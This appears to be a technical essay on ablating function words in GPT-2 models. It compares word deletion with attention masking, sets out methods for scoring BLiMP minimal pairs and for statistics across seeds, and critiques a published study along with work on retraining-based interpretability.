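As long as deletion doesn't change the tokens of the remaining words, masking and ordinary deletion can give those words different vectors only because the words are numbered differently. In GPT-2, the vectors can differ only from "rebecca" onward, since it is the first word whose number changes.

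Deletion gives words new neighbours only in the sense that it changes their position numbers. Whether "that" is deleted or masked, the model cannot use it, so "thought" is the last word before "rebecca" that the model can use. The position numbers of "thought" and "rebecca" are consecutive after deletion and two apart after masking.

Masking hides a word's identity but leaves a gap in the position numbers. If a researcher masks only function words, every gap shows where one was. Function words are mostly at the edges of phrases, so the gaps could help a model find the phrases. Masking therefore tests what the words' identities and contents contribute when the model still has some information about their positions.

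Research on images suggests that a model can exploit gaps in its input. Covert and colleagues ranked the patches of each image by importance, then tested the ranking by removing the top patches and retraining a classifier on what was left. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, but theirs did worse than several rival methods. They suspected that the holes revealed the position and shape of the missing object. When they retrained the classifier without position information, their ranking produced the fastest fall, at least when they removed only a few patches. However, that classifier was trained on images with holes, so the result does not show that a model trained on complete input could also use the gaps.

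In image research, removing a patch normally leaves a gap. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, wanted to avoid the skewed predictions that blacked-out pixels can cause. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, added the position information, and only then dropped the unwanted patches, so the others kept their original positions. They call this "dropping tokens", but because the positions are kept, it is equivalent to masking by the relation above. Their findings therefore apply more directly to masked words than to deleted ones.

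Ordinary training text has no such gaps. When GPT-2 learns to predict the word after position 7, it can always use all seven positions, never just 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Developers can also train models on input with gaps. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, describes a training method that hides the same randomly chosen tokens from every head by setting their scores to minus infinity. Without such training, a model receives the incomplete string "brian thought rebecca criticizing him" whether words are deleted or masked, but masking also leaves gaps in the position numbers that the model has never seen, while deletion keeps the numbering ordinary.

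## Scoring ablated sentences

Deletion and masking end in the same comparison: the model passes a test item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is a product of many small numbers, so programs usually add logarithms instead. Hu and colleagues write the score as

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. The sentence with the higher sum also has the higher probability.

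### What cancels in a minimal pair

In the test sentences of Yang and colleagues, the example pair ends with a full stop: "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him ." against the same words with "himself". Every word up to "criticizing" follows the same words in both sentences, so its term has the same value in both sums and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If $c$ stands for "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing", what remains is

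$$S_{\text{him}} - S_{\text{himself}} = \log\frac{p(\text{him} \mid c)}{p(\text{himself} \mid c)} + \log\frac{p(\text{.} \mid c\ \text{him})}{p(\text{.} \mid c\ \text{himself})}$$

The result no longer includes the probabilities of "that" and "was". These words can affect it only as part of the context $c$, and this is the influence an ablation is meant to test.

The probability of the full stop can offset much of the difference between two sentences' scores. Suppose the model gives "him", the right answer, a probability of 0.04 and "himself" 0.02, which puts the sentence with "him" ahead by 0.69 in log probability. If the model then gives the full stop a probability of 0.3 after "him" and 0.5 after "himself", because a sentence is more likely to continue after "him", the lead shrinks by 0.51 and the model still passes, but by only 0.18.

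Warstadt and colleagues compared this full-sentence score with a "one-prefix" score, which uses only the critical word after a shared beginning. The two gave similar results on average, but not for every phenomenon. On pairs like "him" and "himself", Transformer-XL did much worse with the full-sentence score than with the one-prefix score, while GPT-2 did better. In an ablation, it is useful to add the one-prefix score because it shows whether a drop arises at the critical word or after it.

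Some studies divide the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens, as Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) did in *From Parallels to Divergence* when they tested GPT-2 models on 96 artificial languages. Division can reverse which sentence scores higher if the two differ in token count. For example, a sentence of 8 tokens with a sum of −30 scores higher than one of 9 tokens with a sum of −31, but their averages are −3.75 and −3.44, so the longer sentence scores higher after division. Researchers have to use the same scoring rule before and after the ablation.

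### Predictions made from a masked position

In a left-to-right model, the output at each position predicts the next token, as *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) notes. The model therefore predicts "criticizing" from the position of "was". Normally this is harmless, because the position of "was" contains information from all the words before it. *Attamba* (2024), a design for more efficient attention, relies on this accumulation of information from earlier words.

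Attention masking can invalidate the score. If "was" can attend only to itself, the model has to predict "criticizing" from just the word "was" and its position number, when the researcher wanted to know how well the model predicts without that function word.

The mask does not harm the comparison between "him" and "himself". It spoils the predictions of "rebecca" (made from "that") and "criticizing" (made from "was"), but equally in both sentences, so their scores still cancel. The critical word comes after "criticizing", which is not masked, so the model can still use "brian", "thought" and "rebecca" to predict it.

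It does matter when the critical word directly follows a function word. One BLiMP pair contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture", which is wrong because pictures cannot respect anyone. What the model can use to choose between "waitresses" and "picture" depends on the treatment:

| Treatment | Position that makes the prediction | Words it can use |
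|---|---|---|
| None | some | amanda, was, respected, by, some |
| Attention blocked to and from function words | some | some |
| Attention blocked only to function words | some | amanda, respected, some |
| Function words deleted | respected | amanda, respected |

With attention blocked in both directions, the model can use only "some" to choose between "waitresses" and "picture". "Some" often comes before plural nouns, which favours "waitresses", but "picture" is a far more common word. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model knows who can respect whom. If accuracy falls on such pairs, much of the drop may come from losing "respected", a content word that the mask was meant to preserve.

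Blocking attention only to function words lets the model use the content words again, but it doesn't hide "some", because the vector at that position starts out as the vector for "some" and no attention mask removes it.

Deletion avoids both problems, since the model now makes its prediction at "respected", but here it changes the rule that the pair tests. Without "was" and "by", the sentence becomes "amanda respected waitresses", in which Amanda does the respecting. People can respect a picture, so "waitresses" is still the better ending only because "picture" needs a determiner.

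The problem affects a good part of BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues print one example for each of their nine sets on argument structure (which verbs can take which subjects and objects). In seven of the nine, the critical word directly follows a determiner or an auxiliary verb (counting "couldn't" as one), as in "Some glaciers are vaporizing" against "Some glaciers are scaring". A function word at the start of a sentence doesn't cause this problem. In "The dress crumples" against "The dresses crumples", there are no words before "the" to mask, so the model's prediction of "dress" or "dresses" is the same with or without the mask.

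A researcher can repair the score by taking the probability of the next content word from the model's output at the last kept word, here "respected". By the equivalence in the previous section, this gives the same score as deletion with the old position numbers. The model assigns high probability to "by" or a determiner after "respected", so both nouns get low probabilities, but the comparison between them again uses the right words. Without the repair, masking and ordinary deletion differ in more than position numbers, and the scoring may cause part of any gap between their drops. Yang and colleagues blocked attention in both directions and do not say how they scored the word after a masked one, so their masking results may include this effect.

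### Whether masked words count

Masked words are still in the text, so the model assigns them probabilities, which are included in the full-sentence sum. These probabilities cancel when the two sentences of a pair are compared if the masked words come before the critical word, but they may differ if the masked words come after it. In another BLiMP pair, the grammatical sentence ends in "have toured that art gallery", and the ungrammatical one differs only in using "coped" instead of "toured", so "that art gallery" comes after the critical word.

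A determiner such as "that" is quite likely after "toured" but should be unlikely after "coped", where the model should assign a high probability to "with". Including the probability of "that" in the score therefore helps the model choose the right sentence, but it does so by using the identity of a function word, which the mask was meant to remove.

When testing how much a model relies on function words, it is better to leave those words' own probabilities out of the sentence score. Deletion does this automatically, because a deleted word has no probability to count. The intact sentences then need to be scored the same way, or the drop will include the change in scoring. Suppose a model scores 80% on intact sentences when every word counts, 76% on intact sentences when only the kept words count, and 70% on masked sentences when only the kept words count. Of the 10-point drop, 4 points come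 from no longer scoring the function words, and only the other 6 come from masking them.

Even with "that" left out, the mask still removes some of the evidence. If "that" attends only to itself, the model predicts "art" from "that" alone, and the prediction is the same in both sentences as long as "toured" and "coped" have the same number of tokens. "Art" therefore cancels too, although it would have carried some evidence in the intact sentences, since people tour art galleries. With the mask, the fit between the verb and its object can show only at "gallery" and the full stop.

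### The floor at 50%

A model that guesses gets half the pairs right, so accuracy has limited room to fall. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on ordinary English start at 72.7%, which is 22.7 points above chance. A model that starts at 67.0% has only 17 points to lose. To allow for this, one can divide the drop by the margin above chance:

$$\text{normalized drop} = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - 50}$$

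Here $A$ is accuracy in percent. Take a hypothetical drop of 10 points:

| Intact accuracy | Margin above chance | Hypothetical drop | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.7% | 22.7 points | 10 points | 44% |
| 67.0% | 17.0 points | 10 points | 59% |

The formula makes sense if a model reliably gets some pairs right and performs at chance on the rest. If the reliable share is $k$, the model's accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 72.7% then gives a $k$ of 45.4%, and 62.7% gives 25.4%, so the model has lost 44% of its reliable share. The same calculation gives a loss of 59% for the model that starts at 67.0%.

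A model can score below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, if it consistently gives the wrong sentence a higher probability. Transformer-XL got only 20% right on a BLiMP set with questions like "What could Alan discover he has run around?". If an ablation made its choices on that set random, its accuracy would rise to about 50% without any improvement in how it handles grammar. In an average over many sets, such gains can hide real losses elsewhere, so results for each set are worth reporting alongside the total.

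The normalized drop is also unstable for weak models. A model that starts at 52% and loses one point has lost half its margin over 50% chance, but a loss that small could easily be noise. Reporting raw accuracy before and after ablation lets readers calculate either measure.

### Training seeds and paired tests

Two models trained on the same text with the same settings still differ if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. Testing a claim about models trained in a certain way therefore requires several models, each trained from a different seed. For a claim about one particular trained model, the main uncertainty is whether other test sentences would give the same drop.

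In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, using nine new random seeds for each size. Training went mostly the same way across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. An experiment with three seeds could easily miss such a run, or include one and get a third of its data from it.

Testing on more sentences does not remove the uncertainty from training seeds. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) compares two ways of splitting text into tokens, using three seeds for each and all 67,000 BLiMP pairs. The gap between the two methods was 4.0 points in models with 85 million parameters and 2.9 points in models with 996 million, a drop of 1.1 points. Resampling the test pairs gave an interval of 0.8 to 1.4 for the drop, but the paper warns that this interval leaves out that uncertainty. The drop had a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds, and with only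 three seeds a standard 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 2.3, so the gap may not have shrunk at all.

For an ablation, each seed supplies a natural pair of scores, since the same model takes the test before and after. A paired t-test works with the drop for each seed, so it ignores differences in how good the models were to begin with:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean drop, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the drops, and $n$ is the number of seeds. With three seeds, $t$ must exceed 4.30 to reach the usual 5% threshold, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Drops of 8, 10 and 12 points give $t = 8.7$ and $p = 0.01$. Drops of 4, 10 and 16 points have the same mean but give $t = 2.9$ and $p = 0.10$. All three models still got worse in the second case, and by the same amount on average, so the higher $p$ is not evidence that the model ignores the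 cue.

The t-test also assumes that drops are normally distributed across seeds, which can't be checked with only three seeds. A sign test, which uses only whether each drop is positive or negative, avoids this assumption, but with three seeds its two-sided $p$ can't fall below 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds, and with six, all the drops must have the same sign.

Researchers can pair scores by grammatical phenomenon as well as by seed. Twelve phenomena and three seeds then give 36 pairs instead of three, and often a much smaller $p$-value. But the twelve scores from one model all reflect that model's peculiarities, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Readers therefore need to know what was paired, which Yang and colleagues do not specify for their paired t-tests.

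### What accuracy hides

Accuracy records only which sentence won. The margin, $S(\text{good}) - S(\text{bad})$, also records by how much. Three invented pairs show the difference:

| Pair | Intact margin | Ablated margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | right both times |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | right, then wrong |
| C | −1.0 | −4.0 | wrong both times |

In pair A, the good sentence went from being about 150 times as probable as the bad one to less than three times as probable. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, only the much smaller one in pair B. A model with several cues to the right answer may lose one and still get nearly every pair right, so margins are better than accuracy for detecting reliance on a cue when other cues can replace it.

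There is some evidence that the size of a margin is informative. Hu and colleagues found that log-probability differences within pairs correlate with differences in how acceptable people find the two sentences, in both English and Chinese. Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more often right when its margin was larger, though this held much less consistently for the other three models they tested. These results come from intact sentences and may not carry over unchanged to ablated ones such as "brian thought rebecca criticizing him".

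Even when accuracy stays the same, the model may be getting different pairs right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which two versions of a model, trained from different seeds, both scored 60% but shared only 20% of their predictions. Similarly, if an ablation changes 150 of 1,000 pairs from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 10 points even though 200 outcomes changed. Counting the changes in each direction takes no extra runs of the model.

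Deleting a word can also increase the margin. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) measures how the log probability of the next word changes when one earlier token's contribution is removed. The probability usually fell but sometimes rose, and the tokens whose removal raised it had no easily interpretable relation to the predicted word. The average margin can therefore stay level while individual margins change a lot, and a few extreme pairs can dominate it, so the median and spread are worth reporting too.

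Unfamiliar input can also shrink margins, even on pairs where the function words had never helped.

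## The function-word experiment on GPT-2 models

Experiments in which people learn small artificial languages suggest that function words help learners most when they are frequent, go reliably with particular kinds of phrase, and stand at the edges of phrases. Yang and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from the same three properties. They trained models on natural English and on six versions of it that disturb one or more of these properties, and compared the models' grammar on BLiMP. Finally, they deleted and masked function words at test time to find out which models had come to rely on them.

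Most ablation studies start from a trained model, so they can't vary how informative the cue was during training. Here the team controlled that, for example by training one model on text in which the choice of function word was random. That model can hardly have learned to use that choice as a cue.

### Seven versions of English

All the models use the GPT-2 Small design and started from random weights. Each trained on about 76 million words of lowercase Wikipedia text, going through it ten times. For each version of English, the team trained three models with different seeds. They also trained a new tokenizer for each version because the alterations change the vocabulary. Speech to children would have suited a study of language learning better, but one of the alterations depends on a parser (a program that works out which words belong together), and parsers are less accurate on such speech.

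The paper illustrates the versions with one sentence:

| Version | Change to the function words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural English | none | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden |
| NoFunction | all removed | dog happily chasing dog garden |
| FiveFunction | one form for each class | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden |
| MoreFunction | ten invented forms for each word | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden |
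| BigramDep | chosen by the word that follows | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden |
| RandomDep | chosen at random | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden |
| WithinBoundary | moved next to the word they attach to | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden |

FiveFunction and MoreFunction change how often each form occurs. In FiveFunction, "a", "another" and "the" all become "the", which is then extremely common but no longer distinguishes one determiner from another. In MoreFunction, each of the 116 function words has ten possible replacements, all plausible non-words generated by a program, so each form occurs far less often than the original word did.

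BigramDep and RandomDep keep the positions of function words but scramble their association with kinds of phrase. In BigramDep, the function word is still predictable, but it depends only on the next word, so "by" comes before "dog" both times. RandomDep removes that regularity too, so "dog" follows "by" the first time and "at" the second.

WithinBoundary is meant to move function words away from the edges of phrases. It moves 55% of function words and affects more than 99% of the training sentences, but the example shows that the change to a sentence can be mild. "Is" moves past "happily" to stand beside "chasing", the word it attaches to. "A" and "another" already stand next to "dog" and stay where they are. "In the garden" becomes "the in garden", but both function words are still at the front of the phrase and would still count as standing at an edge under the rule the team used for its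 count across languages. Only "is" has moved away from the edge of its phrase. If this version turns out to do little harm, the reason may be that it left many of the edges marked.

### What the released models add

Yang's Hugging Face account, xiulinyang, hosts the trained models, each with a card describing its training. The card for *GPT2_natural_function_53*, a natural-English model, lists 6,422 training steps per pass through the text. The card for *GPT2_no_function_67*, a NoFunction model, lists 4,702, or 27% fewer. Each step covers 128 sequences, and the paper gives a sequence length of 128 tokens. If every sequence was full, the natural-English text had about 105 million tokens and the NoFunction text about 77 million.

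The difference of 28 million tokens is a fair estimate of the number of function words. That is roughly 37% of the 76 million words, or nine words in an average sentence of 25 words.

The NoFunction and natural English models differed in the amount of training as well as in the presence of function words, which also complicates the comparison. Since every model made ten passes over its training text, the NoFunction model's weights were updated only 47,020 times, compared with 64,220 for natural English. This may not matter much, because the NoFunction model was trained on the same content words equally often.

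The model cards don't quite match the paper. They list a learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) of 0.0001, while the paper gives 0.0005. They also list 10,000 warm-up steps, during which the rate rises to its full value, but the paper specifies a tenth of the training, which would be 6,422 steps for natural English. The cards don't identify which version of the paper the models belong to. Anyone who reruns the ablations on the released models should first check that the models reproduce the published accuracies on intact sentences.

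### Accuracy before ablation

Each model was tested on BLiMP in its own version of English, so the test sentences for the RandomDep models, for instance, had random function words. After the filtering described earlier, 54 of the 67 sets remained. Average accuracy was 72.7% for natural English and 60.7% for NoFunction, with the other five versions in between. Even without function words, models scored above chance by a little under half as much as the natural English models did.

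The team also trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. These did worse than the GPT-2 models on every version, so the GPT-2 models had learned something beyond short word sequences. The 5-gram models did better on BigramDep than on natural English, which is evidence that the alteration made function words more predictable from their immediate neighbours, as intended.

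Yang and colleagues did not compare the models by how well they predict text, because the alterations themselves make the text easier or harder to predict. The cards show how misleading that comparison would have been. The loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token, is 3.72 for the natural-English model and 4.35 in xiulinyang's *GPT2_more_function_67*. The MoreFunction model thus looks much worse. But suppose each of the ten invented forms was equally likely. Guessing which one comes next then costs an extra $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for every function word. With function words making up about 27% of the tokens, the expected increase in loss is

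$$0.27 \times 2.30 \approx 0.62$$

The actual increase is 0.63, and nearly all of it could come from having to guess among interchangeable forms, which has nothing to do with grammar. The cards are for models with different seeds, so the closeness of the match may be partly due to chance. The share of tokens guessed correctly is no better as a measure. It is 31.0% for the NoFunction model and 26.8% for the MoreFunction model, although NoFunction had the lowest BLiMP score of all the models.

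To test the differences on BLiMP, the team fitted a regression that accounts for some phenomena being harder and some seeds performing better than others. Most of the altered versions scored significantly lower than natural English, but FiveFunction did not. A separate paired t-test of WithinBoundary against natural English gave p = 0.08. With so few seeds, this result is consistent with either a real drop in score or no difference.

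Yang and colleagues use these results to propose a "Goldilocks effect", in which function words help most when each is frequent enough to learn and the set is varied enough to be informative. The evidence for the frequency condition is stronger, because MoreFunction, which makes each form rarer, significantly reduced accuracy. The variety condition depends on FiveFunction, which makes the forms too uniform. Its accuracy was lower than that of natural English, but not significantly. This difference may be real, but three seeds aren't enough to establish it.

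They also rank the three properties, with frequency first, association with phrases second, and position at phrase edges last. They suggest that edges help a learner find phrases, which models can also do by other means, while associations help it tell what kind of phrase each one is. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking compares alterations of very different strength. NoFunction, which has the largest effect, removes all three properties at once, while WithinBoundary leaves 45% of function words in place.

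The damage also varied by phenomenon. The alterations hardly affected the BLiMP sets on words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar word nearby. An average over BLiMP therefore mixes phenomena that depend on function words with others that don't.

### Attention to function words

Before the ablations, the team looked for attention heads that specialize in function words. The method has three steps:

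1. For each word in a test sentence, find the other word with which it has the strongest attention connection in a given head. The connection counts in whichever direction it runs.
2. Calculate the share of words whose strongest connection is with a function word:

$$S_F(h,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f_{h,l}(x_i) \in F]$$

Here $f_{h,l}(x_i)$ is the word most strongly connected to $x_i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $F$ is the set of function words, and the term in the sum is 1 if that word belongs to $F$ and 0 if it doesn't.

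3. For each BLiMP set, pick the head with the highest share, then count how many sets each head wins.

In models trained on natural English, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, won most of the sets. The winners were much more scattered in MoreFunction and RandomDep, and FiveFunction fell in between. WithinBoundary also had more scattered winners than natural English, although its BLiMP scores were similar. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models with similar accuracy can work differently inside.

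The differences between versions are interesting, but the measure has weaknesses. It always selects a single best head, even when that head leads by a tiny margin, and in that case a small change could spread the wins across many heads. Some winning heads may also have little to do with grammar. As noted earlier, models often place spare attention on the first token, and many BLiMP sentences begin with a determiner. In those sentences, a head that attends to the first token regardless of what it is would count as a function-word head.

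Even a head that does track function words may contribute nothing to the model's answer, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

### Deletion

In the deletion test, the team removed function words from the test sentences for every model except NoFunction. Overall, deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did. Accuracy fell most for the natural-English models and least for those trained on scrambled associations. The paper shows these drops only in a chart, so they are ranked here without exact sizes.

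Deletion erases the differences between the versions, so the order needs careful interpretation, even though it looks like good evidence that models come to rely on function words when the words are informative. Removing the function words from any row in the table of examples leaves "dog happily chasing dog garden". All six models were therefore tested on the same shortened text, and any difference in their drops comes from how well they scored on their own intact sentences and how well they scored on this shared text.

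Suppose every model scored 58% on the shortened test. The natural-English model would have dropped 14.7 points and a model that began at 66% would have dropped 8, so the drops would rank the models in the same order as their starting scores. The natural-English model would still have gained more from having function words present, but it would perform no worse than the other models without them. Publishing the accuracies after deletion, as well as the differences, would show whether it does perform worse.

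RandomDep was almost bound to show only a small drop. A random function word carries no information about the phrase around it, so deleting it removes little that the model could have used. But the result does give a rough idea of how much damage deletion does for other reasons. Deleting random words still renumbers the remaining words and brings them together in new combinations. If this alone were enough to ruin the model's judgments, RandomDep should have shown a large drop too.

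The larger drop for natural English could have causes other than lost information. The RandomDep model learned from text in which all sorts of words could stand before "dog", so it may have learned to give little weight to immediate neighbours. Those neighbours are more informative in natural English, so a model trained on it could rely on them more and lose more accuracy when they are unusual. The RandomDep models also started with lower accuracy, so they had less room to fall.

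### Masking

The masking test used each model's own version of English and blocked attention both to and from the function words. Yang and colleagues do not say in the paper which layers the mask covered, or whether the masked words' own probabilities counted towards the sentence scores. Both details could change the results, for the reasons given in the last two sections.

As with deletion, the models ended up with very similar input. Here are the position numbers of the content words in the example, assuming that every word is one token:

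| Input | dog | happily | chasing | dog | garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English, masked | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| WithinBoundary, masked | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Either version, deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

FiveFunction, MoreFunction, BigramDep and RandomDep all give the same numbers as natural English because they change only which function words appear. These models therefore see the same content words in the same places in a masked sentence, at least when they predict from a content word.

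Under masking, MoreFunction had the largest average drop, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Yang and colleagues call the masking results less stable across runs than the deletion results. The size of the drop seems odd because MoreFunction's function words are individually rare and the team had found no small group of heads devoted to them.

With three seeds, a single unusual run can put a version at the top of the ranking and also keep its drop from being statistically significant. For example, hypothetical drops of 2, 4 and 21 points average 9 but give p = 0.27, while drops of 5, 6 and 7 average 6 and give p = 0.01. MoreFunction's rank is therefore weak evidence of how much its models relied on function words, but the nonsignificant result doesn't show that they ignored them.

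The invented words in MoreFunction seem to take up about as many tokens as the real ones, since the cards list 6,417 steps per pass for the MoreFunction model and 6,422 for the natural English model. A large drop is therefore unlikely to come from the tokenizer splitting invented words into several pieces, which would make masking leave wider gaps in MoreFunction than in the other versions.

The scoring might be a better explanation. With attention blocked in both directions, a model has to predict the word after a masked function word from that function word alone. A natural-English model was trained on millions of instances of "the" and can predict well what may follow it. "Tho" is much less frequent in a MoreFunction model's training data, so that model's prediction may be poorer. This would lower its score on some pairs even if it had not relied more on function words in the intact sentences.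 Whether this happened depends on scoring details that the paper leaves out.

The same detail affects BigramDep in the opposite direction. In BigramDep, the following word determines the function word, so "by" is a strong hint that a word like "dog" comes next. Blocking attention doesn't remove this hint, because the model predicts "dog" from the position of "by". The function word can also differ between the two sentences of a minimal pair if it comes right before the critical word. Masking therefore keeps much of the information in BigramDep's function words, while deletion removes it.

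### Two versions of the results

The ranking of the models changed between versions of the paper. Yang and colleagues published the study in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, after a first preprint in January. The preprint gave a different order:

| Treatment | January preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | natural English, FiveFunction and WithinBoundary fell most; MoreFunction and RandomDep fell little | natural English fell most; models trained on scrambled associations fell least |
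| Masking | the same three fell most; WithinBoundary fell further than natural English; BigramDep held up fairly well | MoreFunction fell most, but not significantly |

The two accounts of deletion agree on the main points. In both, natural English is among the versions that fell most, and RandomDep is among those that fell little. For masking, MoreFunction had one of the smallest drops in the first account and the largest in the second, so it isn't settled which kinds of training text make a model sensitive to masking.

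Yang and colleagues also inferred that the WithinBoundary models relied more on the identity of function words and less on their position, because WithinBoundary fell further than natural English under masking, which keeps the words' positions visible. The larger drop doesn't establish this, since the WithinBoundary models might have been more easily disrupted by masked input of any kind. It would be more informative to compare the deletion drop with the masking drop within each version. If WithinBoundary models made less use of position, keeping the positions should help them less, and the difference between the two drops should be smaller than for natural English.

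### Whether the gap measures position

Yang and colleagues interpret the overall gap between deletion and masking in a similar way. Deletion did more harm, and only deletion changes the position numbers of the content words, so they infer that the models were using positional information.

With a mask in every layer and predictions made only from content words, the two treatments differ only in position numbers, as shown earlier, so any difference in results would have to come from position in some sense. But deletion could do harm either because the model loses information about where the function words stood or because the new numbers mislead it. In the example, deletion makes the second "dog" and "garden" neighbours, as if the sentence were about a dog garden, while masking keeps them three places apart. A model might do better with masking because it can infer from the gap that a new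 phrase starts before "garden", or just because it avoids the false compound.

Other effects of the two treatments also enter the gap. If they simply add up, the difference between the drops is

$$D_{\text{deletion}} - D_{\text{masking}} = V + M + L - G - S$$

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| $V$ | what the model gains from knowing where function words stood |
| $M$ | harm from misleading neighbours after deletion |
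| $L$ | help from function-word information that gets past the mask |
| $G$ | harm that only masking does, through gaps in the numbering and predictions made from masked words |
| $S$ | help that deletion gives by shortening the distance between related words |

The authors draw a conclusion about $V$, but a positive gap shows only that the first three effects together outweigh the last two. $V$ could be zero if $M$ or $L$ were large enough, or it could be larger than the gap, since $G$ and $S$ offset it. Leakage is a particular concern because the paper doesn't specify the layers or the scoring.

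The RandomDep version partly tests whether the location of function words is useful on its own. It scrambles the words' associations, which makes their identity useless, but leaves their location unchanged. If location alone were useful, models trained on this version should have learned to use it, and deleting function words should have hurt them noticeably. Instead, these models had the smallest drops from deletion.

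That result weakens the case for a strong positional effect but doesn't rule one out. The RandomDep models may never have learned to use the location of function words, perhaps because location is useful only when function words are reliably linked to phrases. Natural English has that link, so models trained on it could have learned to use both identity and location.

These results cover only small models of written English. In languages such as Turkish, word endings express much of what English expresses with separate function words, and deleting or masking whole words would not test a model's reliance on those endings.

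## Lost information or unfamiliar input

A drop in accuracy may come from the lost cue or from the unfamiliar input. Most research on telling the two apart concerns image and text classifiers, so it applies only indirectly to grammar tests.

### Retraining on the reduced input

Researchers often test which pixels an image classifier uses by blanking some out and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that blanked images come from a different distribution than the training images, so the fall may have little to do with what the missing pixels showed. To check, they trained new classifiers on images blanked in the same way.

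They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each damaged image, an average colour replaced a random 90% of the pixels:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole | whole | 76.68% |
| whole | 90% replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% replaced | 90% replaced | 63.53% |

Going by the first two rows alone, the missing pixels seem to contain nearly everything the classifier needs. The third row shows that the remaining tenth is enough for most images, provided that the classifier has trained on such images. The drop of 76.18 points splits into two parts:

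$$76.68 - 0.5 = (76.68 - 63.53) + (63.53 - 0.5) = 13.15 + 63.03$$

Retraining removes 63 points of the 76-point drop, or 83%. Roughly, the remaining 13 points are due to lost information and the 63 points to unfamiliarity. The split is inexact because a classifier trained on damaged images can learn to use faint clues that the original ignored in favor of better ones. Part of the 63 points may therefore come from the new classifier's use of those clues.

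Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one under study. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. Language often repeats information in this way. In "those dogs are barking", three words mark the plural, so a model trained without "those" and "are" might lose little accuracy, even if the original model used both.

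A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much retraining can change the result. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial examples, each with 16 numbers and a label to predict. Four of the numbers contained a weak signal about the label. All 16 contained the same strong noise, in differing amounts, plus a little noise of their own. The team fitted a linear model and then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the team had removed all twelve and started on the other four.

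They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly marks useless numbers as important. This is true of the data, but I am less sure it holds for the model.

 

The twelve numbers measure the shared noise, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. In the simplest case, one number is signal plus noise, a second is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. Removing the second number at test time ruins the prediction because the model relied on it, even though that number alone contains no information about the label.

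After retraining, the linear model did not need the twelve numbers because the other four contain the shared noise in different proportions, so it could combine them to cancel the noise. The drop without retraining was therefore evidence that the model had relied on features the task did not require. Function words could work similarly. The word "that" does not determine whether "him" or "himself" is right, but it can help a model interpret the words that do.

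Retraining can also introduce errors. Hooker and colleagues used retraining in a benchmark that grades maps of the important pixels in an image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias in these grades related to how blurry the maps are, so a good grade does not guarantee that a map picked out the right pixels.

### What a drop shows about one model

Hase and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that, for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because the researcher replaced some features and that changed the prediction. Asking what the model would have predicted if it had been trained on such input means asking about a different model.

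Deleting or masking a cue can show that the removal causes a drop in performance, but most researchers want to know whether the model relies on the cue. Reliance is a stronger claim, because it means that losing the cue's information causes the drop. If someone replaced "that" with a row of random letters, the replacement would cause any drop that followed, but the whole drop wouldn't measure what "that" contributes, because some of it could come from the random letters themselves.

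Hase and colleagues give what they consider a stronger reason to avoid unfamiliar input. Training data determine how a model responds to inputs like those it has seen. For other inputs, the response depends more on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the settings the developers chose. People who read that a word was important to a prediction expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data, but it may instead reflect the random seed.

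Their example is a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much the word "wonderful" matters, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never occurs in the labelled data. Suppose that two models trained from different seeds both give "wonderful" a 99% chance of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 50% and the other 90%. The word's importance is then 49 points in one model and 9 in the other, although both learned the same thing about it. (These figures are invented.)

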